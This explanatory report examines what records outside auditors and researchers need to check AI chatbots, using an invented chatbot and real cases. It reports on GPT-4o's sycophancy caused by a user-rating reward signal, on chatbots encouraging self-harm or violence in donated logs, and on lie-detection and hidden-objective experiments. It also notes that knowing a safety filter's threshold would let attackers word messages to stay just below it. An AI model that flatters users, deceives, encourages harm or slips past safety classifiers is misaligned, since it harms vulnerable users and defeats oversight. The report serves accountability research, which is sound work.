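# Access for regulators and researchers to AI model records and anonymised chat logs

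## What records would a safety audit examine, and who would examine them?

In a safety audit, someone outside the company responsible for an AI system examines whether the system is as safe as the law requires or the company claims. Anyone can test a chatbot by sending it a worrying message, but the reply shows only how it handled that message. The provider, meaning the company that develops the model or offers it to users, holds records of the instructions it gave the system, how it trained the model, the results of its own tests, and other users' conversations.

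Outsiders rarely see AI providers' records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most capable systems, reports that most third-party assessments still rely on public information and public products. Providers that do open their files usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public seldom learns. Governments have focused mostly on information from before a model's release, such as test results. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) argues that this information cannot fully predict a system's effects, because the risks depend on how people use it. This has led to a dispute over whether regulators and researchers should see providers' records, including people's conversations, and in what form.

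### Four kinds of record

Brundage and colleagues list more than thirty sources an auditor might use, including board minutes and casual conversations with staff. Four kinds of record relate most directly to how a model behaves. Suppose a provider runs a chatbot called Tern (the chatbot and its records are invented).

**Model documentation** is the written record of how the provider built, tested and released the model, including its risk assessments. Tern's might report that replies met the provider's standard in 94% of 1,200 test conversations about self-harm, but in 81% of conversations with more than fifty turns. Providers often publish a summary called a "system card". The full file would also include the test questions, the scoring rules and the model's answers.

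**Fine-tuning records** cover the training a provider does after the first, very large round to adjust the model's behaviour. They show the data, the reward signals (scores used to determine which replies the training favours) and the decisions made. An entry for Tern reads: "Run 14, 3 March. Added 6,000 dialogues with model answers by clinicians. Raised the weight on user satisfaction from 0.2 to 0.3. Long-chat safety score fell two points. Product lead approved." Testing the finished chatbot would not reveal that somebody saw the drop and went ahead.

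**A guardrail specification** sets out the rules, filters and thresholds meant to keep the model within limits. It also includes the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's first message. Tern's specification includes these instructions: "If the self-harm classifier scores a message above 0.80, show the local crisis line. Never give instructions." A classifier is a program that sorts messages into categories and scores each one.

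**Interaction logs** are the stored records of conversations, or of sessions in which a model carries out tasks as an agent. A log of a conversation is a chat log. The public can see what one looks like in WildChat, a dataset that researchers collected by offering free use of OpenAI's models to people who agreed to share their chats. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, list its contents: the full text, plus the model, time, number of turns, language, country and state, a scrambled network address and technical details of the request. An earlier version's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, also shows safety flags for each message, among them one for self-harm intent, with a numerical score. An entry for Tern on the same pattern might read:

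| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Conversation and turn | c-48213, turn 37 |
| Model version | Tern 3.1 |
| Time | 14 March, 02:17 UTC |
| Speaker | User |
| Text | "Honestly, everyone would manage fine without me." |
| Language and place | English; Tasmania, Australia |
| Network address, scrambled | 9c1e77… |
| Browser details | Phone browser, English |
| Self-harm intent | Flag: no. Score: 0.62 |
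| Redaction | One phone number removed |

No crisis line appeared because the score of 0.62 was below Tern's threshold of 0.80. An auditor would need both the log and the specification to understand this failure, because the log shows the missed warning without its cause, and the rule looks reasonable on its own.

Providers may store other records alongside the conversation. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short, model-written notes about earlier warning signs that may matter in a later chat. OpenAI keeps them only for a limited time, so they may no longer exist if an audit takes place a year after an incident.

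### A test case: suicidal intent

An audit is well suited to checking whether a chatbot responds to signs of suicidal intent as its provider says it does, because providers have made fairly definite claims. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it trains ChatGPT to refuse self-harm instructions and to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help, such as the 988 crisis line in the United States. It also admitted that these safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. By May 2026, OpenAI had also promised, in *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, that ChatGPT would alert a person the user has nominated if automated systems and then trained reviewers see a serious safety concern. OpenAI aims to complete that review in under an hour.

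To check claims like these, an examiner would need different records for different parts of the question.

| Part of the question | Where the answer lies |
|---|---|
| What should the chatbot do, and at what score does a safeguard start? | Guardrail specification, with its earlier versions |
| Did the provider train the model to do it, and at what cost to other aims? | Fine-tuning records |
| Did it work in tests, including long conversations? | Model documentation |
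| What happened when real users showed these signs? | Chat logs, including messages that no classifier flagged |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) partly describes all four. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses, and clinicians drafted ideal replies. An updated model complied with the desired behaviour 91% of the time on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for its predecessor. OpenAI also estimated from real use that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The post includes results and a few sample replies, but an outsider would need the guides and the underlying conversations to check them. The guides are especially important because the clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another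 only 71% to 77% of the time.

According to the same post, 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five. An auditor will therefore want to start from messages that the provider's classifier has already flagged. But OpenAI admitted that its classifier underestimated the severity of some messages, so a sound audit needs some randomly sampled messages as well as flagged ones.

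One chat history has already become evidence in court. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. In their complaint, quoted by Tech Policy Press, they state that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence. OpenAI cited the same history in responding that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both counts could be accurate. The family later added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed ChatGPT's self-harm guardrails in the months before the death, as eWeek reported. The chat log alone cannot settle that allegation, but dated versions of the guardrail specification might.

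### Who examines the records

A **regulator** is a public authority with legal powers. It can order a provider to produce records and penalise a refusal, and it answers to the courts and to the government or legislature that created it. Because it may have to prove a breach, it needs the rules that applied on a particular date, evidence of what happened under them, and staff who can interpret both. California already has an enforceable duty on suicidal intent. A 2025 law, SB 243, requires chatbot platforms to have protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *SB 1119* (2026).

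An **auditor the provider must hire** is in a more awkward position, because the provider normally pays for the audit but other people rely on the findings. The law sets at least part of what the auditor must check. Legislators also try to make the auditor answerable to someone besides the client. Under California's SB 1119, a 2026 bill on companion chatbots and children, the lead auditor certifies the results under penalty of perjury, according to CalMatters' summary. Brundage and colleagues would add disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry.

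Such an auditor needs everything within the scope of the audit, interviews with staff, and a way to confirm that the provider has left nothing out. Brundage and colleagues separate verification, which confirms a specific claim, from evaluation, which measures or analyses how a system or company performs. The scope matters because an auditor with a mandate only for verification could confirm that Tern shows a crisis line above 0.80 and pass it without evaluating whether 0.80 is a sensible threshold.

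An **accredited researcher** is an independent researcher whom a public body has approved for access to non-public data. EU law uses the term "vetted researcher". The researcher chooses the question, which might not be on any checklist, such as whether Tern misses more warnings in Portuguese than in English. This work needs a narrower set of records than a full audit, but often more detailed ones. It also requires freedom to publish and protection from lawsuits. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, lists claims for breach of contract or copyright among the main risks that researchers face. It also gives reasons for vetting researchers, namely the privacy of the people in the data and the security of the system. Accredited researchers answer to the body that approved them, usually to a university ethics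 board, and to other scholars who can dispute the result. The EU's Digital Services Act already provides for researchers' access to data from very large online platforms and search engines. The Irish Times reported that the European Commission placed ChatGPT in this class in August 2026.

### Access to the model

Access to a model's records is different from access to the model itself. With **black-box access**, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and see its outputs. With **white-box access**, an evaluator can inspect its weights (the numbers set by training) or its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). Evaluators call the levels in between grey-box; an evaluator might, for example, see the probability the model gives to each possible next word. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds the term "outside-the-box"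 access for documentation, code, training data, deployment details and internal test results. Most of what an auditor would request about Tern falls in this last category.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any auditor should at least be able to do black-box testing, because it provides evidence of how the actual system behaves and can be used whatever the system's internal design. But Casper and colleagues point out that it does not let an auditor study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If Tern responds to a disturbing message by suggesting a crisis line, the tester cannot tell whether the model produced that reply or a filter inserted it. The difference matters if another company builds on the same model without the filter.

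White-box access can help separate other causes. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users' politics. If a classifier cannot distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's internal representations, that is stronger evidence against flattery than any number of sample replies. A similar test on Tern could check the activations for traces of a user's distress when the reply did not address it. Finding them would suggest that the model detected the distress but failed to respond to it.

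Time limits what an examiner can learn at any of these levels. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat time as a separate part of access and note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. No level of access to the model shows what real users encountered, so a tester who writes a fifty-turn conversation has to guess what users would say.

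### Degrees of anonymity

People use "anonymised" to mean several different things. Suppose the user in Tern's log then mentions that she teaches chemistry at the only school on a small island, which she names, and that her brother is in rehab.

**De-identified data** lacks names and other direct identifiers. For example, a provider might delete a user's name and phone number from a chat log but leave references to her island, school and brother. Anyone who lives on the island would still know who she is.

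**Pseudonymised data** replaces each identifier with a consistent code, so one person's conversations stay linked. WildChat does this by "hashing" network addresses, using a formula that always turns the same address into the same string of characters. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used those strings to link chats that might come from one user. After discarding addresses that looked like shared networks, it had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. An address is only a rough stand-in for a person, and the paper treats its findings about individual users with caution.

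**Anonymised data** must meet the much stricter standard that nobody can link it to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used. Anonymising the teacher's conversation would mean removing the island, the school, the brother and perhaps some of her phrasing, which may leave little to study.

**Aggregated data** consists of counts or summaries across many users, with no individual records. For example, an aggregated report might state, "In March, 1,840 conversations crossed the 0.80 threshold, and Tern showed a crisis line in 97% of them."

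WildChat's makers removed personal information where they detected it. Ma and colleagues still handled the logs as sensitive and published only aggregate patterns.

Each step towards anonymity removes information that an audit could use. OpenAI says that warning signs can be spread over separate conversations, each of which looks harmless alone. To test whether ChatGPT detects them, an examiner has to know which conversations came from the same user, which requires at least pseudonymised data. The aggregate figure for Tern protects the teacher's privacy well, but her message scored 0.62 and was not counted.

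### Confidences and secrets

Chat logs contain private information about users and the people they mention. Stein and colleagues observe that users may type in personal details because they expect privacy. The people mentioned may not be users themselves, like the teacher's brother, who never used Tern. An auditor reading the logs would see more than OpenAI shares with the trusted contact a user has chosen for emergencies. ChatGPT's alert to that contact gives only the general reason, with no chat details or transcripts.

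The other three kinds of record contain the provider's secrets. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. Tern's fine-tuning records could well qualify, since a competitor would like to know which data and reward weights worked. Guardrail specifications also raise a security concern. Charnock and colleagues warn that leaked knowledge of a safety classifier's weaknesses could help attackers. Anyone who knew Tern's threshold and could estimate a message's score might word messages to stay just below the threshold.

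When a provider signs a non-disclosure agreement with an evaluator, it agrees to share its own secrets. The teacher is not a party to that agreement, which may stop the evaluator from passing her words on but does not stop the evaluator from reading them.

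## What do model documentation, fine-tuning records and guardrail specifications reveal?

In 2024, Casper and colleagues rejected the view that enough test messages to a chatbot will eventually reveal any dangerous behaviour, which a provider that wants to keep its records closed can use to argue that auditors don't need them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published the same year, left open when an auditor needs more than black-box access. Sarah Cen, who co-wrote that paper, has since helped to run an experiment on the question.

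### How far testing can go

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) varied three resources an auditor might have: access to the model's internals, data (the number of queries or, in one task, transcripts) and compute. They used a small neural network, called a probe, as the auditor. It received what an auditor with a given level of access would see, and was trained on labelled examples to reach a verdict. They measured compute by the number of parameters (weights) in the probe. For every combination of the three resources, they trained a probe 64 times and scored it on cases that were not in its training data.

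The lowest level of access was the model's answer alone. The next level was the raw score behind the answer, followed by the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The probe had access to the layer nearest the output first.

One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap is 0.15. The researchers built 1,650 small classifiers with different gaps and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor already has.

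Detecting a dishonest developer was much harder from outside. In this task, the auditor requests the model's response to one input, and the developer sometimes returns the model's response to a similar input that the model classified the opposite way. The targets were another 1,500 small classifiers. The score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the probe saw only yes-or-no answers, it stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the classifier's raw score raised the average AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer added another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little improvement.

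The task closest to a chatbot audit was lie detection, on four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. In the transcripts, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, and a system prompt tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. Llama, under orders to deceive, replied that Bishkek was a traditional Kyrgyz dish and not a city. The probe saw the question and the reply but never the system prompt. These are the average AUROC scores for the four models, using the largest probe:

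| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Using a single hidden layer helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts, and adding the other five layers helped very little. Making the probe 25 times larger improved results by at most 0.035.

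Goyal and colleagues call two resources "fungible" if an auditor can replace some of one with more of the other and do equally well. This was possible on Mistral, one of the four models, where the probe scored about the same with word probabilities and 1,000 transcripts (0.86) as with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts (0.85). If a provider refused access to the hidden layer, the auditor could ask for 900 more transcripts instead. That would be a poor trade on Qwen, where the probe reached only 0.88 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layer, but 0.98 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. In the manipulation task, no number of queries made up for seeing only the answers. A rule that fixed one level of access for every audit would therefore require too much in some cases and too little in others.

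The lie-detection scores also overstate how well the probes work. On kinds of lie absent from their training data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one of these settings, a user announces a harmful purpose and asks a multiple-choice question, and the model picks a letter it would not otherwise choose. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance in this setting, and extra access lowered Llama's score from 0.57 with word probabilities to 0.49 with every layer. An auditor of a real chatbot would not know in advance which kind of lie to train the probes to detect.

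The classifiers in the other two tasks took five inputs and had fewer than 900 parameters each, so those exact figures should not be applied to a chatbot. The experiment also did not test documentation or logs, the records that matter most to an audit, though Goyal and colleagues mention that later work could add them to the framework. The evidence for what records contribute comes from cases, and a 2025 ChatGPT update is an unusually useful one because all three kinds of record are relevant to it.

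### Model documentation

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, and on 2 May published a long account of what had gone wrong, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

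By that account, the "offline" evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of test questions before release, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good test results more weight than the testers' unease and released the new version.

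Outside testing would have caught the behaviour itself, at least after release, since OpenAI saw it after a weekend of early use and user feedback. But an outsider could not have learned by chatting with the model that some testers had doubts before the launch, or that the company had never included sycophancy in its launch tests. Full model documentation would include both facts.

The missing test is probably the more valuable discovery, because it affects more than one release. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how it wants its models to behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy. An auditor could have compared the behaviours OpenAI said it wanted to avoid with those it tested for, and found the gap before anyone wrote the April update. The same comparison would have revealed other gaps. According to OpenAI, the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered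 direct harm by malicious users, and it used its hallucination and deception tests more to track overall progress than to stop a release.

The provider writes its own documentation. In the manipulation experiment, the auditor had to rely on the developer's account of the model's answers and did no better than chance. An auditor who receives only a table of test scores is in much the same position. To check the scores, the auditor needs to rerun a sample of the tests on the live system, which requires the full file behind the scores rather than a summary.

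### Fine-tuning records

There is some experimental evidence that this kind of record is useful, but it is thin. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which teams had to discover a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to queries through an API (the standard channel for outside software) did not. This fits the idea that a model's training can explain things that don't show in its replies. But this was one game with one query-only team, and the successful team had both weights and training data, so the result doesn't show how much the data alone would have helped.

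The GPT-4o update helps show what to look for in fine-tuning records. OpenAI first trains a model on examples of ideal replies, then applies reward signals to replies the model writes itself. Some signals measure whether a reply is correct, and others measure whether it is safe or whether users like it. The choice of signals and the weight given to each shape how the finished model behaves.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable replies.

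Several changes that are each good can combine into a bad one, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into a café, and Tern can give a frank reply or a flattering one. On the main reward signal, the frank reply scores 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. On users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they score 0.4 and 0.9. The provider then makes those ratings count for 30% of the total reward. Another team lets Tern use details it remembers about the user, which makes the flattering reply look more helpful and raises its score on the main signal to 0.6.

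| Training set-up (invented figures) | Reward for frank reply | Reward for flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Thumbs count for 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both changes | 0.68 | 0.69 |

In the last row, the flattering reply scores 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69, more than the frank reply. Either change alone leaves the frank reply ahead, so engineers who tested them one at a time would approve both. Someone testing Tern from outside would notice only that it had become nicer, but an auditor with the list of signals and weights for the combined run could do this calculation.

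OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), dated 29 April, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A longer account a few days later added the new reward signal, the weakened main signal and the testers' doubts. It is candid by industry standards, but OpenAI hedges about the cause ("we believe", "may have played a part") and gives no weights, so outsiders have to take the diagnosis on trust. With the complete fine-tuning record, an auditor could check it by having the provider repeat the training without the thumbs signal and seeing whether the sycophancy went away.

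OpenAI's own staff had all of these records and still went ahead with the launch, so an auditor with the same records would not necessarily have prevented it. Fine-tuning records are more dependable after a failure, when they let someone other than the provider work out what caused it and whether anyone had foreseen it.

### Guardrail specifications

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the sycophancy. The company said this was a quick way to mitigate much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours.

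Someone who used GPT-4o on Saturday, early on Monday and again on Wednesday would have used three different systems with the same name. Saturday's was the new model with its original system prompt, early Monday's was the new model with a revised system prompt, and Wednesday's was the old model again. To an outside observer, the change on Sunday night would have looked like a change in the model. Even white-box access would not have explained it, because the weights did not change. The explanation is in the dated versions of the system prompt, but OpenAI's account does not quote either one.

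The lie-detection experiment also supports this point, though it was not designed to. Its probe used the reply, the word probabilities and the hidden layers to work out whether a model was lying, but the system prompt contained a plain instruction to give the wrong answer. An auditor with access to that prompt would have had most of the solution. The models sometimes ignored the instruction and told the truth, so the auditor would still need to compare the prompt with the reply.

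That limit applies to guardrail specifications in general. They show what the provider intended the system to do and when those intentions changed, but not whether the system complied. When Tern missed the teacher's message, its filter was working exactly as the provider had set it. If the filter had malfunctioned, it would have needed a different repair, and a regulator would probably have judged the case differently.

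### How much providers publish

Since 2023 a group of researchers from Stanford and other universities has scored AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025, covers 13 companies and the flagship model each had in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

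The average in 2024 was 58, and the researchers say that transparency has deteriorated. The drop is hard to interpret because they rewrote the questions between the two editions. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. A company could have disclosed as much as before and still lost points. The project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives better evidence that companies are disclosing less. Only 30% of the companies that the researchers approached agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs published how much computing and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

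For the three kinds of record, the index gives this picture of the 13 companies:

| Record | What the companies published |
|---|---|
| Model documentation | 12 gave results of capability tests. 4 tested for risks before release and published the results at release. 1 gave the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests. |
| Fine-tuning records | About half described their training stages and objectives. 8 listed the safety measures they added in later training. 3 published tests of whether their measures worked. |
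| Guardrail specifications | All 13 stated which uses they permit and prohibit. At least 3 disclosed a default system prompt. |

The figure for system prompts is a minimum. AI21 Labs, Anthropic and IBM earned full marks on a group of four questions that includes one on the system prompt, but other companies may have earned that point and lost another. The point is also easy to earn, because a company needs to disclose the default prompt for only one of the channels through which it offers the model, and could keep the prompt behind its most popular app secret.

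Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for the imbalance in the first row. Good capability results help sell a model, whereas published risks could expose a company to liability and lawsuits. They also found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that disclosure, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects capability or training on the test questions.

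Even a perfect score on the index would not give an auditor the information the GPT-4o case required. None of the 100 questions covers the weights on a model's reward signals or the score at which a filter steps in. Seven companies publish "risk thresholds", which lawmakers in the US and the EU have begun to require, but these are levels of danger at which a company would hold back a model or test it further, not settings like Tern's 0.80. The index measures what the public can read, so this is no criticism of it. But a company can be among the most open in the industry and still have published very little of the file an auditor would need.

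### When an accurate document describes another system

A complete and truthful document can also mislead an auditor if the provider has since changed the system. Between GPT-4o's launch in ChatGPT in May 2024 and the May 2025 account, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. The company says it publishes system cards describing its safety testing for "big new launches". A reader researching the GPT-4o of April 2025 could have studied the 2024 launch documents, found no errors and learned nothing about the thumbs signal.

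Release notes should fill the gap, and all 13 companies in the index earned the point for publishing a change log. OpenAI earned it for o3, but conceded that its ChatGPT release notes had contained too little about the changes it was making. It had expected the April update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it proactively. OpenAI promised to announce such updates in future, whether subtle or not, and to explain their known limitations. Six of the companies, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions, which makes it even harder to match a document to a model.

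A system card usually describes a model, but people use a product built around it, with a system prompt, filters and sometimes a memory of earlier chats. OpenAI reported that memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, so a test on fresh accounts could have understated it. Providers may also serve a "quantized" version of a model, with its weights rounded to save computing, and the index has a question on whether they disclose this. Several versions may also be in use at once. OpenAI's A/B tests give some users a different model from everyone else, and Google told the index's researchers that it may release a new model to a small share of users before phasing it in by country and language.

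An auditor therefore has to establish which system each document describes before relying on it. Suppose Tern's provider rewrote the system prompt on 10 March but kept the version number 3.1. The chat log from 14 March, in which Tern missed a user's distress, gives the model version as "Tern 3.1". An auditor who looked up that number might find documentation that was accurate for the February prompt, and blame the failure on instructions that Tern was no longer following. To avoid this mistake, the auditor needs the provider to have stored the model version, prompt version and filter settings with each conversation.

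## What do interaction logs reveal that tests and documents do not?

Only records of ordinary use can show how often ChatGPT fails people who mention suicide to it. OpenAI's updated model scored 91% on a set of test conversations about self-harm and suicide, but OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to make the model fail, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The score therefore does not mean that the model fails 9% of the people who mention suicide.

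Logs can also show how a chatbot's behaviour shifts over hundreds of messages, which users encounter problems, and whether a safeguard activated when it should have. How well they show this depends on whether they come from a public dataset, a provider's study of its own users, or users who chose to donate them.

### Public datasets

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,039,785 conversations that people had with the researchers' free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. A similar dataset, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), contains a million conversations with 25 models. The great advantage of both is that anyone can download them and check other people's work on them.

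Many of the people in the WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M logs were only trying something out. WildChat conversations averaged about 2.5 turns (a turn is one message and its reply), and only 3.7% went beyond ten. LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations averaged two. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as evaluation sessions, in which people probe and compare models and tend to put adversarial or explicit prompts near the start.

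WildChat has since grown to 4.7 million conversations, but *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found that nearly 95% of WildChat users had only one conversation. The later months also contain huge spikes of activity that does not look like conversation, so *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses only data from before September 2024. An auditor studying how Tern responds to someone who returns every night for a month would learn little from either dataset. WildChat's users also had to agree to publication before they could chat, so people in distress may well have held back.

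Researchers then make their own exclusions. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) sampled 100,000 WildChat conversations after removing any tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. This suits a study of everyday help that goes wrong, but safety auditors would want some of those conversations included.

Estimates from chat logs can depend heavily on definitions. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a classifier over 620,699 WildChat conversations. They put the share about mental health at 0.21% when they counted only conversations in which an identifiable real person explicitly sought help with a psychological problem, and at 4.90%, about 23 times as high, when they counted every conversation that touched on the subject. A provider and a critic could therefore quote very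 different figures from the same logs, both accurately.

### Providers' own studies

A provider can study far more conversations, with people who are using the product for their own purposes. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, most of them OpenAI staff, sampled about 1.1 million conversations. A language model classified one message from each, so no person read any of them. Only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection.

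The sample left out people who said they were under 18, people who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their chats, deleted conversations, banned accounts and anyone who had not logged in. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of general ChatGPT use. But a 16-year-old like Adam Raine would be missing if he had given his real age, and so would any conversation that a user regretted and deleted.

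OpenAI's October 2025 figures cover rarer and more serious cases. Besides the figures on suicide, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT were 0.15% and 0.03%. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in July 2025, so 0.07% would be roughly 490,000 people. OpenAI gives no sample size or margin of error for these estimates, and says they may change substantially as it refines its definitions and methods.

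*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as expressions of loneliness. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The cues appeared regularly among the tenth of users with the most cues, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average across users would have hidden this group. Finding it required linking each person's conversations, which a provider can do for millions of accounts.

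*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a comparable study published by Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. It found severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, for instance because Claude had confirmed a delusion. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 and 300,000 cases daily. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had suspected that a similar tendency in user ratings contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy.

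According to *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Anthropic has since analysed another million conversations, from March and April 2026, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. This doesn't show that people confide more in Claude than in ChatGPT, whose figure was 1.9%, because each company defined its own category, and "personal guidance" is different from "relationships and personal reflection".

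### Donated logs

Users can also download their chat histories and give them to researchers. The 300 donors in the study by Karnam and colleagues contributed 138,000 conversations, which averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 2.6 for WildChat's most active users. Many of the donated conversations took place long before the study began, so the donors had no reason to behave differently because of it. Donors can also answer questions about themselves, which helps show who runs into trouble. Phang and colleagues point out that ChatGPT did not even collect its users' gender. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) recorded the age, gender and country of its 1,252 donors, who were in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria.

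The most detailed evidence about serious harm comes from only 19 people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from users who reported psychological harm, several of whom had told their stories to journalists. A language model labelled the messages, and two researchers then read every one it had labelled as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 messages expressing thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. It did worse with the 82 messages about harming others, discouraging violence in only 16.7% of cases. The paper's chart shows that it encouraged the violent thoughts in a third of cases, although the text gives 17%.

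After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation lasted more than twice as long on average. This is a correlation, and Moore and colleagues do not claim to know whether such messages prolong conversations or people who talk for hours are more likely to send them.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested the effect of length directly. It took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 of the donors, stopped at each user message and had other models write the next reply. Most stretches had up to 20 messages. When the researchers added the preceding 350 messages, the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A provider that tested only short conversations would have measured the lower rate. The public version has only the short stretches, because the researchers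 could not reliably de-identify the long ones.

The experiment also shows that a newer model has not necessarily improved if it does better on a test made from logs than the chatbots did in the original conversations. In those conversations, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief. GPT-4o had written most of those replies, yet when it answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%. The researchers expected a drop, because they had picked conversations that had gone badly.

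| Study | Whose conversations | Number | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Users of a free chatbot who agreed to publication | 1.04 million | At least one of two tools flagged 10.5% of user messages as toxic; both flagged 3.7% |
| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | People trying out and comparing models | 1 million | One tool flagged 3.1% of user messages as toxic, in a sample checked by Zhao and colleagues |
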